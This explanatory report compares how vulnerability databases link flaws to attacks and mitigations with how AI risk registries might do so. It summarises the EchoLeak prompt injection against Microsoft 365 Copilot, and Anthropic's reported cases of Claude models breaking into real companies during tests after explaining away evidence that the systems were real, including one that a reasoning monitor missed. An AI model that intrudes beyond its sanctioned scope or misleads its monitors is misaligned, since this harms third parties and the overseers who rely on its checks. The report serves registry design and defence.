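# What vulnerability databases teach about linking AI risks to attacks and defenses

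## How vulnerability records are linked, and what AI risk registries hold

A vulnerability database is a public list of known flaws in software and hardware. Its entries are usually CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), each consisting of an identifier and a short record for one disclosed flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), often the companies that made the faulty products, assign the identifiers and publish the records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It also adds details to many of them, a process called enrichment, including how severe the flaw is, which products have it, what type of mistake caused it, and where to read more. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much smaller list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which contains only flaws that attackers have used.

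MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, runs three catalogues whose entries are more general than individual flaws. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists weakness types, the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. Version 5.0, of October 2026, has 956 weakness types, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) describes 559 general ways of exploiting weaknesses, by MITRE's count. ATT&CK lists the tactics and techniques that real attackers have used, along with mitigations, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack. Its section on enterprise systems has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

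Shared identifiers connect these databases. Othman, Rossi and Russo (2024) explain in *Cybersecurity Defenses* that a technique number connects ATT&CK to CAPEC, a CWE number connects CAPEC to CWE, and a CVE number connects CWE to individual flaws. They describe ATT&CK and CVE as separated, so a reader has to go through CWE and CAPEC to get from a flaw to a technique. In this report, a link is a stated relation between two records, and an indirect link is a relation inferred between the first and last records in a chain of two or more links.

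Researchers, companies and volunteers have built comparable collections for AI. An AI risk registry is a maintained collection of records about AI hazards, flaws, incidents or attacks, whatever its publisher calls it. A hazard is a way an AI system could cause harm, with or without an attacker. People who consult these registries mostly want to know what to do. If a registry lists hazards without linking them to attacks or defenses, a practitioner learns little more than that a problem exists. If the links are unsound, she may do the wrong thing with some confidence that it is right. Software security has been making such links for about twenty years, so it is the natural place to learn what goes wrong, though it is less clear how much of that experience applies to AI.

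### One vulnerability, from Cisco's record to a mitigation

CVE-2024-20439 is a severe but simple flaw in the Cisco Smart Licensing Utility, a program customers use to manage their Cisco licenses. The program contained an undocumented administrator account with a fixed password, so anyone who knew the password could log in over the network with administrative rights. Cisco found the flaw internally and, as the CNA for its own products, wrote the CVE record itself and published it on September 4, 2024.

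The CNA's record, which MITRE's *CVE-2024-20439* (2024) reproduces in full, has a description, three affected versions (2.0.0, 2.1.0 and 2.2.0), a reference to Cisco's security advisory, a weakness type (CWE-912, "Hidden Functionality") and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. This is more detail than people often expect from a CNA's record, which they describe as bare until NIST fills it in. The score follows from a fixed set of ratings under a standard called CVSS: an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, the attack is not complex, it requires no existing privileges or user action, and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. The administrators who run the product are the first to use a record like this.

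NIST's analysts then added to the record. *FKIE_CVE-2024-20439* (2024), a copy of the NVD entry republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response center, CIRCL, shows who supplied each part. NIST scored the flaw separately and also arrived at 9.8. It added a machine-readable product identifier with a version range, from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.3.0, which would cover any intermediate release missing from Cisco's list of three. It also chose a different weakness type, CWE-798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials". The entry now lists both types, and both apply because the account was hidden and its password was hard-coded.

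Vulnerability scanners need details such as version ranges. Tenable's *Cisco Smart Licensing Utility (CSLU) 2.x < 2.3.0* (2024) documents a check for the company's Nessus scanner that looks for 2.x installations below 2.3.0. A security team runs the scanner across its network and gets a list of machines to update.

CISA added the next link on March 31, 2025, nearly seven months after Cisco published the record, by listing the flaw in the KEV catalog. Cisco had learned that month that somebody was trying to exploit it. NIST's change history for the entry gives a due date of April 21 and a required action: apply the vendor's mitigations, or stop using the product if there are none. Federal agencies have to meet such dates, and other organizations use the catalog to decide what to fix first. The day after the listing, Tenable updated its check, changing the entry on exploits from none known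 to available.

NIST would handle the same flaw somewhat differently today. It used to try to analyze every CVE, but in April 2026 it announced that it would enrich only those that meet certain criteria, because submissions were growing and it could not clear its backlog (NIST, 2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), those are flaws in the KEV catalog, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST has also stopped routinely scoring flaws that a CNA has already scored, so the second 9.8 would now appear only if somebody asked for it.

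Every link so far starts from the flaw itself, but the remaining links start from its type and are less dependable.

MITRE's *CWE-798* is of use mainly to people who design and test software. Its advice for a password that guards a product's own login is to drop the built-in password and make the user choose a strong one at first login. Cisco could have followed that advice; a customer cannot. The entry also contains a warning that matters later on. A hard-coded password is the same in every installation, and administrators usually cannot change or disable it without modifying the program or patching it. (MITRE advises some care with the label, too, and suggests that analysts consider narrower types, such as one for hard-coded passwords only.)

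MITRE's CAPEC editors decide which weakness types an attack pattern exploits. Designers and testers can use these patterns to think through how somebody might attack a product. In CIRCL's copy of the editors' links, NIST's label for the flaw, CWE-798, appears under two patterns: trying common or default usernames and passwords, and reading sensitive constants out of an executable file. The label from Cisco, the CNA, is CWE-912, which appears under neither. A tool that used Cisco's label would therefore miss both patterns, while one that used NIST's would find them.

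A broader weakness type links to too many attack patterns. *ThreatLinker* (Ciavotta, Palma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CVE-2021-22986, a flaw in a network product from F5. Its weakness type, "Improper Input Validation", covers a very wide range of mistakes and leads to many attack patterns, including parameter injection, command injection and the splitting of web responses. The links alone don't show which of these an attacker would use against the F5 product. Ciavotta and colleagues found explicit links from a CVE to an attack pattern only in limited cases.

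The links from the Cisco flaw are easier to follow. MITRE's *CAPEC-70*, the pattern for common and default passwords, maps to one ATT&CK sub-technique, "Valid Accounts: Default Accounts". Defenders work from the ATT&CK catalogue day to day, and the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes them building detection rules and security controls on it. The sub-technique's page, MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020), lists two mitigations. Defenders can require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, and they can change default usernames and passwords immediately after installation.

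Cisco, the manufacturer, instead offers software updates and states that there are no workarounds. Customers had no documentation of the account, and going by MITRE's description of the weakness, they probably could not have changed the password even if they had known about it. An operator who followed the chain to its end and changed every default password on her list would still be running vulnerable software, and might well think she had fixed the problem. Cisco's statement also rules out multi-factor authentication, since that would be a workaround too. Neither MITRE nor Cisco makes this comparison; it is an inference from their pages.

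Oddly, no single link in the chain is a mistake. The flaw is a hard-coded credential, and attackers do exploit hard-coded credentials by trying known passwords. ATT&CK lists the Stuxnet malware, which used a hard-coded database password, as an example of the sub-technique. Changing default passwords is also excellent advice in many cases. CAPEC-70 recounts attacks in 2019 on an internet phone, an office printer and a video decoder, and in two of the three cases the customer had left the manufacturer's password in place, so the mitigation would have helped. But the sub-technique covers both passwords that customers can change and passwords that they cannot, and the mitigation works only for the first kind. Someone who follows the links from end to end will infer that changing passwords fixes CVE-2024-20439, which MITRE never stated.

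The shorter route would have worked well for the operator, since Cisco's record links directly to the advisory and the action listed in CISA's entry is to follow the vendor's instructions. This example shows that a chain of defensible links can end in bad advice, though one flaw isn't enough to tell how often the longer route fails.

### What one record is in the AI collections

Every CVE is a flaw in some product, but the AI collections share no common unit, so readers have to check what kind of thing each one records.

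Each record in the MIT AI Risk Repository is a statement, taken from a published paper or report, of how AI might cause harm, whether or not that harm has ever occurred. The same project has a separate taxonomy of mitigations. The AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, records events, such as an autonomous car killing a pedestrian or a facial recognition system contributing to a wrongful arrest. One incident can have many reports. The database held 759 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), and 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports as of March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also tracks events, though at the start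 of 2025 it did not accept submissions from the public. The AIAAIC Repository tracks controversies as well as incidents.

The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, comes closest to the CVE list in form. It has entries for general vulnerabilities and, under them, reports of concrete cases, but Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website. ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Each attack record describes a technique, such as poisoning a model, and like ATT&CK, ATLAS also lists mitigations. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its rankings of web security risks, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models, in which each entry covers a family of problems. Its separate AI Security and Privacy Guide describes attack types and controls.

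Two reviews describe what five of these collections attach to their records. Agarwal and Nene compared the fields of the two main incident databases in early 2025, and Krawczyk and colleagues surveyed a wider set of sources in March 2026. Some fields may have changed since then.

| Collection | One record is | What the reviews describe as attached to it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near-harm | Reports of the event; alleged deployer and developer; harmed parties; optional labels for harm, sector, attacker intent and type of failure | Agarwal and Nene; Krawczyk and colleagues |
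| AIAAIC Repository | An incident or controversy | Country, sector, system, technology, purpose, deployer, developer, issues, harms | Agarwal and Nene |
| AVID | A vulnerability, or a report of one | Reports under a vulnerability; risk domain, category and lifecycle stage | Krawczyk and colleagues |
| ATLAS | An attack technique | Attackers' tactics and procedures | Krawczyk and colleagues |
| OWASP AI Security and Privacy Guide | An attack type | Recommended controls | Krawczyk and colleagues |

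The optional labels in the first row may be of little use for finding all incidents with a given cause. They come from separate taxonomies, and one of these, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, links an incident to its technical causes. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that annotators fill in such labels inconsistently and that most reports have only the core fields.

Neither incident database has a core field for the cause of an incident, its severity or the version of the AI application. Agarwal and Nene regard these as serious gaps and propose a common format of 30 fields that would fill them. Their format would help anyone who wants to count or compare incidents. But it has no field for an attack technique or a mitigation, so its records still would not link practitioners to anything they could do.

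The collections also disagree about what belongs in them. AIAAIC includes smog from gas turbines at a data center belonging to the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene argue that the smog should not count as an AI incident because no AI application caused it. Someone interested in the environmental effects of AI might reasonably want to keep it. The CVE list has borderline cases too, but a dispute over whether a power supply is part of its subject would be hard to imagine.

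### Where the comparison with software is weak

Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID report on a small language model that labels the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative. When given the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in" followed by the name of a country, the model gives biased results that depend on the country. A Twitter user pointed this out in March 2022, and AVID's report dates from 2025. The report classifies the problem under ethics, specifically discrimination and group fairness, at the deployment stage.

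This record can't be linked the way the Cisco flaw was, because nobody attacked anything. The model behaves this way for every user, including well-intentioned ones, so there is no attack pattern, and no technique in ATT&CK or ATLAS, to link it to. Leaving those links blank is correct here, whereas in a software database a blank would more likely mean that nobody had made the link yet. Many events in the AI Incident Database also had no adversary, including the case of the car that killed a pedestrian.

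The bias also has no fixed release comparable to Cisco's version 2.3.0. The remedy the AVID report mentions is a note in the model card, the description published with a model, that lists the bias as known. This helps developers who read the card before choosing a model, but it does not change how the model behaves. A vulnerability scanner can mark a machine as safe once it runs the fixed release, but no comparable test exists for a bias of this kind. A developer has to judge whether the bias matters for her purpose, and it may not if she never gives the model the names of countries.

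Missing version information is a problem even when somebody does change the system. Tenable's check works because Cisco numbered its releases and stated which ones had the flaw. The AVID report gives only the model's name, and the two incident databases do not record versions. A company that uses an AI service therefore cannot tell whether a two-year-old incident concerns the system it uses now.

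Some record writers also know more about causes than others. Cisco wrote its own record after finding its own mistake, and it had the source code. The AI Incident Database rightly uses the terms "alleged" deployer and "alleged" harm, because much of its material comes from people outside the companies concerned. They can usually establish that something happened but often not why, and linking a flaw to its weakness type depends on knowing why.

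The comparison with software is fairly close for AI hazards that involve an attacker, such as data poisoning, model theft and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. The software catalogues are also starting to cover AI. CWE 5.0 lets its editors attach a mitigation to a stage in the development of an AI system, and the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that concern AI. The comparison is harder to apply to hazards without an attacker, and the last steps of the chain, from weakness to attack and from attack to mitigation, may be the wrong ones to copy for them. The more modest lesson of the Cisco flaw applies to both kinds of hazard, because a link is only as reliable as the claim somebody made in drawing it.

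## Deciding what a record is and what each link claims

Anyone who sets up a registry must decide, before drawing the first link, what counts as one record, which relations a link may represent, and what written justification each link needs. These choices explain much of the trouble with the Cisco flaw. Most links in that chain were bare pairs of identifiers, so a reader could easily read more into them than anyone had meant.

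### What counts as one record

The AI Incident Database records evidence separately from events. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define a report as a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident ID is the editors' short account of one event, and a later article or lawsuit about that event becomes another report under the same ID. A danger that has not yet produced an event is an "issue". Editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. By that test, they would probably also leave out the smog from xAI's turbines.

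Other registries divide events differently. On July 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts three incidents and six test runs, since four of the runs attacked the same company. The AI Incident Database has three incident IDs for them and files a single article, Wired's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), under all three. The OECD's monitor has two records of the same three break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) from July and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) from September. A researcher who wants to know how often this happened could correctly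 count two OECD records, three incidents or six test runs.

How records are divided also matters for links, because people count links too. If an editor links an attack technique to both OECD records, one set of break-ins becomes two pieces of evidence that the technique is common.

Dates also depend on the unit. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, the earliest of the four. The AI Incident Database dates it September 9, 2026, when Anthropic reported it, and dates the other three July 30. Sorting the list by date therefore puts the January break-in after the other three.

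### What a link can claim

Six kinds of link cover most of what a practitioner wants to know. No standard uses exactly this set, and the wording in the table is a proposal.

| Link | What it claims | What would support it | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | A condition contributed to a flaw or an event | An investigation, ideally one that changed the condition and watched the result | That it was the only cause, or causes similar events |
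| Exploits | A technique can take advantage of a flaw | A working demonstration or a technical analysis | That anyone has used it outside a test |
| Was observed in | The technique played a part in a real event | Logs, a forensic report or an admission | That the technique is common |
| Reduces | A mitigation makes a hazard or technique less likely to succeed, or less harmful | A comparison with and without the mitigation | That it works against every variant |
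| Detects | A measure notices a hazard or technique | Tests on known cases, with the misses reported | That anyone will respond in time |
| Means the same as | Two records describe the same thing | A comparison of both definitions | Anything, if the match is only approximate |

A registry's software will usually also offer some form of "related to" link, and busy editors will be tempted to use it for everything. An organization's page in the AI Incident Database automatically lists every other organization, person or system that shares an incident with it, which can mean hundreds of names. Atherton and McGregor tell readers not to infer partnership or control from such a listing. Editors can also mark two incidents as related, and Atherton and McGregor warn against treating that as proof of a common cause. A "related to" link is fine for browsing, but nobody can decide what to do from it,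 so it should not count as one of the six.

### What each link has to carry

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format for exchanging information about cyberattacks, offers a good model. MITRE publishes ATT&CK in this format. In STIX, a relationship is a separate record from the two it joins. It has its own identifier, a source, a target, a type such as "exploits" or "mitigates", and the dates it was created and last changed. Its creator can add a name, a description, references to evidence and a level of confidence, and can later withdraw it. People can therefore dispute, correct or withdraw the link without changing either of the joined records, which they couldn't do if the link were just a technique number in a field of a vulnerability record.

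SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, suits the last row of the table. Biomedical researchers developed it largely to match terms across scientific vocabularies. Each mapping has a subject, a relation, an object and a justification, which is the method somebody used to make the match, such as reading both definitions or running software that compares names. A mapping can also include its author, its date and the versions of the two vocabularies. The relation can be exact, close, broader, narrower or merely related. An editor can also negate the relation to record that two similar-looking terms do not match.

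ATLAS would benefit from some of this. In MITRE's data file, the ATLAS tactic reconnaissance has a creation date in 2022, a modification date in 2025 and a reference to ATT&CK's tactic TA0043. The dates belong to the tactic, and the reference contains only an identifier and an address, so a reader can't tell from it whether the two tactics are the same. They differ slightly because the ATLAS description concerns what a victim organization is doing with AI, so an editor following SSSOM would mark the ATT&CK tactic as broader. In CIRCL's 2024 copy of ATLAS, a link between techniques contains only a target and a type.

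Proposed AI vulnerability records tend not to include the source of each claim. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) lists fifteen fields, including root cause, mitigation, report date and reporter. The list is sensible, but the reporter and date apply to the record as a whole. If the mitigation later turns out not to work, the record won't show who proposed it, when, or on what grounds.

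STIX requires dates but leaves the author and evidence optional. SSSOM requires a justification, but one such as "a person compared the definitions" describes a procedure without giving any reason to think the person was right. A registry that borrows from these standards should require an author, a date and some evidence that a reader can check.

### Why true links can make a false chain

Readers can easily draw false conclusions from a chain of security links because the word "some" is missing from the links. Some mushrooms are poisonous, and a champignon is a mushroom, but it doesn't follow that champignons are poisonous. The Cisco chain went wrong in this way, since changing a default password stops only some of the attacks on hard-coded credentials.

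Chains can also miss an answer that is plainly right. CVE-2018-18442 is a flaw that lets an attacker overwhelm a product with network packets, and CAPEC has a matching attack pattern, CAPEC-125, "Flooding". Valence (2023), in *ICAR, a categorical framework to connect vulnerability, threat and asset managements*, describes how Kanakogi and colleagues tried to trace the flaw to this pattern. The CVE carries the weakness label CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", which does not refer to CAPEC-125. A tool that follows the links will therefore offer a defender the patterns listed under CWE-20, ten of which appear in Valence's extract, but not flooding.

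It is hard to say who made a mistake here. A product that accepts unlimited packets does, loosely speaking, fail to validate its input. CAPEC's editors also had good reason not to list flooding under input validation, since most input validation flaws have nothing to do with flooding. Adding the missing link would connect CVE-2018-18442 to flooding, but it would do the same for every other CWE-20 flaw, including the F5 flaw in the previous section, which already had too many patterns. Giving the CVE a second, narrower weakness label would be better. Valence regards the problem as an incomplete mapping rather than a fault in the architecture, because a weakness can list several patterns.

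Kanakogi and colleagues chose to skip the weakness altogether. They used software to compare the text of a CVE with the text of each attack pattern and linked the two directly. Valence thinks this a good strategy, and it has a further merit. A direct link is a claim about this flaw and this pattern, so somebody can check it, whereas nobody ever made the claim at the end of a chain. (How often links are missing from the MITRE chain is a separate matter, which the section on attack techniques takes up.)

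Software can safely infer a few links from others. Valence uses category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them, to work out which paths through the databases must lead back to the same place. If an attack pattern lists a weakness, the weakness should list the pattern. If one weakness is the parent of another, the second is the child of the first. Software can enforce both rules. Valence finds no rule that a narrower weakness shares its parent's attack patterns, though people browsing the catalogue may well assume it does. Exact matches also support safe inferences, because if two records describe the same technique, whatever reduces one reduces the other. A registry can let software make these inferences automatically, but it should present any other indirect link as a suggestion for a person to check. SSSOM has a justification for matches derived by chaining other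 matches together, and a registry would do well to copy it.

### Which AI flaws deserve a record

A link needs a record at each end, and people disagree about which AI problems should have one.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, argues that models should almost never get CVEs. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts proposed model CVEs into ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behavior, such as bias, memorized training data and wrong answers to inputs designed to fool the model. It compares the last group to SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands through a web page. The database runs the commands as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed them on. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, a model that answers a malicious query is working as designed, and the fault lies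 with an application that didn't control access or check for such queries.

The best argument for this view is that a CVE is meant to identify which product has a problem so that people can fix it. Every model can be fooled, and a CVE for this in one particular model would not lead anyone to a patch. In terms of links (not NVIDIA's framing), a fact about all models belongs in a catalogue of types, such as CWE or ATLAS, where one entry can cover them all.

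Fazelnia and colleagues want a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, but their sample record tends to support NVIDIA's position. It covers attacks that reveal whether a certain person's data was used in training, and it names prediction services from Google and Amazon. They list two root causes: the services return the full set of prediction scores, and they don't round the scores enough. Two of their three mitigations, returning fewer scores and rounding them more, change the service without requiring any change to the model.

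NVIDIA allows one exception. If someone has poisoned a model's training data to plant a hidden behavior, the damage is in one identifiable file, and a CVE might help people find it.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) focuses more on the people such a rule leaves out. Suppose a vendor claims that its model is free of demographic bias, an independent auditor agrees, and someone then discovers a bias against a group the auditor never examined. Under the usual definition this is not a vulnerability, because the model has leaked nothing and nobody has broken into it. Yet members of the group need to know about the bias, the vendor needs a chance to correct it, and the auditor needs to test more widely next time. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope, and propose a disclosure system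 for flaws alongside the one for CVEs.

They recognize that some failures are expected. A spam filter will miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way around the filter is valuable. They want reports to meet a statistical standard and want an independent panel to settle disputes. But their definition has an awkward consequence, because it counts a model's known limitations as part of its scope. For the sentiment model in the previous section, the remedy AVID mentions is to list the bias in the model card. Once a developer has done so, the bias is no longer unexpected and arguably no longer a flaw, even though the people it disadvantages are no better off.

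In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with an open-source form that accepts any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts to develop it. They define a flaw by whether a behavior violates an explicit or implicit policy, so a developer cannot remove a flaw just by documenting it. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and, separately, whether someone with bad intent could use it. A further question diverts reports that involve child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit. The form then shows only the follow-up questions that apply and produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to several developers and databases at once.

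For linking, the most useful feature of the FLARE-AI form is that it separates harm from malice. A biased model with no attacker and a security hole with no victims can both get a record without anyone inventing details to fill a field. The form may also help with versions. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's version and how the user reached it, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name. It is still unknown whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, because security researchers have only tried prototypes so far.

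The form's vocabulary needs more work. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. This fairly describes how people talk, but it doesn't help an editor decide whether to file a record as a hazard or a vulnerability.

The two sides are answering somewhat different questions. NVIDIA is asking what should get a CVE, and Cattell and colleagues agree that CVEs, as now defined, do not cover bias. A registry could accept every flaw, as FLARE-AI does, and still follow NVIDIA in attaching each fix to the thing somebody can change. But it could not require every record to have the same links as a CVE. A narrow registry will have fuller links, but it will have no record for someone harmed by a biased model to look up.

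### EchoLeak, a flaw with no known victims

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. An outsider could have made it leak confidential data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered this flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May, according to BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

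The NVD lists the Microsoft 365 Copilot data leak as CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in a product. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and that Microsoft classed it as AI command injection and knew of no exploitation. The leak depends on a language model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, but NVIDIA could accept this record because the CVE is assigned to Copilot, the application, which Microsoft was able to fix.

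ATLAS instead catalogues the method, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will later read. The technique applies to many products, so the ATLAS entry is useful to people who have never used Copilot. But the entry describes only part of what happened. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack had to get past several separate safeguards, so a full record would need more than one "exploits" link.

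The AI Incident Database holds the BleepingComputer article and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) as reports without an incident ID, because its rules don't count an unexploited vulnerability as an incident. The database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes Incident 1218, a different flaw that reportedly let users have Copilot summarize files without leaving a trace in the audit log. Microsoft reportedly fixed that flaw and chose not to assign a CVE, although EchoLeak has one. The difference is defensible, because a gap in an audit log can harm a customer in ordinary use, whereas EchoLeak needed an attacker. But someone who searches only CVEs or only incidents will miss one of the flaws, and no shared identifier would lead them to the other database.

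The link from indirect prompt injection to EchoLeak should be "exploits", not "was observed in", because Microsoft says no attack took place. An editor working from summaries could easily record one anyway. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, apparently because it worked on a product in actual use, and the security company Aviatrix writes of "the attack" in the past tense, as though somebody had suffered one.

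EchoLeak also shows how a chain can mislead in AI security. Filters that look for prompt injection reduce it, and EchoLeak was a prompt injection, but it got past the filter Microsoft already had. BleepingComputer recommends stronger filters and limits on what the assistant may retrieve. This is reasonable advice against the technique. Other vendors may need it too, since Aim Security's technology chief told Dark Reading that the company had found similar flaws on other platforms. The mitigation for CVE-2025-32711 was Microsoft's update, which required nothing from customers. A registry should store the advice against the technique and the fix for the vulnerability as separate links.

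### Claude's break-ins, an intrusion with no outside attacker

The Claude break-ins are harder to record. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open in the environments, which Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had built. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) covers this break-in, and the table lists it beside EchoLeak.

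| Field | EchoLeak | Claude Opus 4.7 break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of record | Flaw | Event |
| System | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude Opus 4.7, in a test environment |
| Affected versions | No use to customers; Microsoft fixed the service centrally | Model known, but the environment matters as much |
| Developer and deployer | Microsoft for both | Anthropic developed it; Anthropic and Irregular deployed it |
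| Harmed party | None known | An unnamed company |
| Outside attacker | Required, but none known | None |
| Techniques | Exploits: indirect prompt injection | Was observed in: basic intrusion methods |
| Fix | Microsoft's update of May 2025 | Isolated test environments, clearer instructions, monitoring |
| Date of event | None | Undisclosed, so editors used July 30, 2026 |

Most of the fields can be filled in, but the cause is a problem because Anthropic's account of it has already changed once. In July, Anthropic judged the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. The OECD's record of September 1 likewise traces the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. On September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity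 incidents*, Anthropic withdrew its confident statements about what Claude had believed. It attributed the behavior partly to biased reasoning, since the models tended to explain away signs that the internet was real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. Without a date on the cause link, readers couldn't tell which account it reflects.

It would be better to record several causal claims, because the evidence for them differs. Anthropic believes that the break-ins would not have happened in isolated environments, and this seems close to certain. The experimental evidence about the role of the models' reasoning differs by model. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed what the models saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software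 package in another test, mostly continued even when the researchers made the environment look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single root cause that explains why training produced such reasoning. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats uncertainty about causes as unavoidable in incident reporting, and in this case the uncertainty remains even though the developer had the transcripts and the model.

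A related case suggests that misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An editor could reasonably mark the two cases as related, but copying the cause from one to the other would be a mistake.

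The "detects" and "reduces" links also need an entry for each break-in. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The classifiers shipped with one of its released models would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning caught two but missed the one by Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. A single link saying that monitoring detects reckless behavior would hide this miss, which occurred in the case that worried Anthropic most.

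A form modeled on security databases might also require an attacker, but every available answer is misleading. Entering Anthropic or Irregular implies that they meant to break into real companies. Entering Claude suggests that the model had a purpose of its own, but Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. Entering an unknown outsider would be the worst choice, because defenders would then try to keep intruders out of the test environment, when the problem was that the model could get out. That entry would also wrongly add the incident to statistics on malicious use.

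The existing forms do not clearly record whether an incident involved a malicious attacker. The AI Incident Database has no attacker field and enters attackers as deployers, so Anthropic and Irregular are listed where a scammer would be in a fraud case. The FLARE-AI form has a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. For a model that attacks real systems on weak grounds, the answer is surely yes, but that doesn't show whether anyone did.

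Leaving out the attack techniques along with the attacker would also be a mistake, because the companies suffered real intrusions through weak passwords and other basic weaknesses, and the usual defenses against those work just as well when the intruder is a model. An editor should keep the technique links, name the model as the system involved, and write "no outside attacker" in the attacker field so that nobody later thinks the field was overlooked.

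## Keeping up with new records

An author, a date and checkable evidence make a link more trustworthy, but they take time to add, and new records keep arriving while the editor works. If records arrive faster than she can link them, most of her registry will eventually have no links. This happened to the NVD in 2024. *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General at the U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, examines what went wrong. Its figures make it possible to treat the backlog as a capacity planning problem.

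### How the backlog formed

NIST pays contractors to enrich NVD records and relies almost entirely on one company at a time. The company it used until 2024 had won the work as a small business, but could not compete for the next contract because a larger firm bought it in January 2021. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but still had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped. CISA had also ended its support, which was nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the NVD's funding. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 but had no fully trained team until November.

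By the start of June, about 13,000 records were waiting to be enriched, and NIST had said publicly that it would clear them by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that this would require enriching about 6,200 records a month. Through the end of 2025, NIST never enriched more than 5,000 in a month. The inspectors estimated that it could have enriched only about 5,300 a month even if every analyst had been trained and had done nothing else.

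Based on the same figures, NIST might have met a mid-November deadline with a full team. Clearing 13,000 records in four months takes 3,250 a month, so the other 2,950 or so must be new records. A full team enriching 5,300 records a month would have cut the backlog by 2,350 a month and finished in mid-November. But NIST had no full team before November, and it also gave its analysts other work, such as answering emails. Apparently nobody did this calculation, since the inspectors found no internal plan behind the September date.

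The backlog of records awaiting enrichment passed 27,000 by the end of 2025. It had doubled through an average shortfall of only about 740 records a month. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. Even at that rate, they would need nearly eight months to work through 27,000 records if no new ones arrived.

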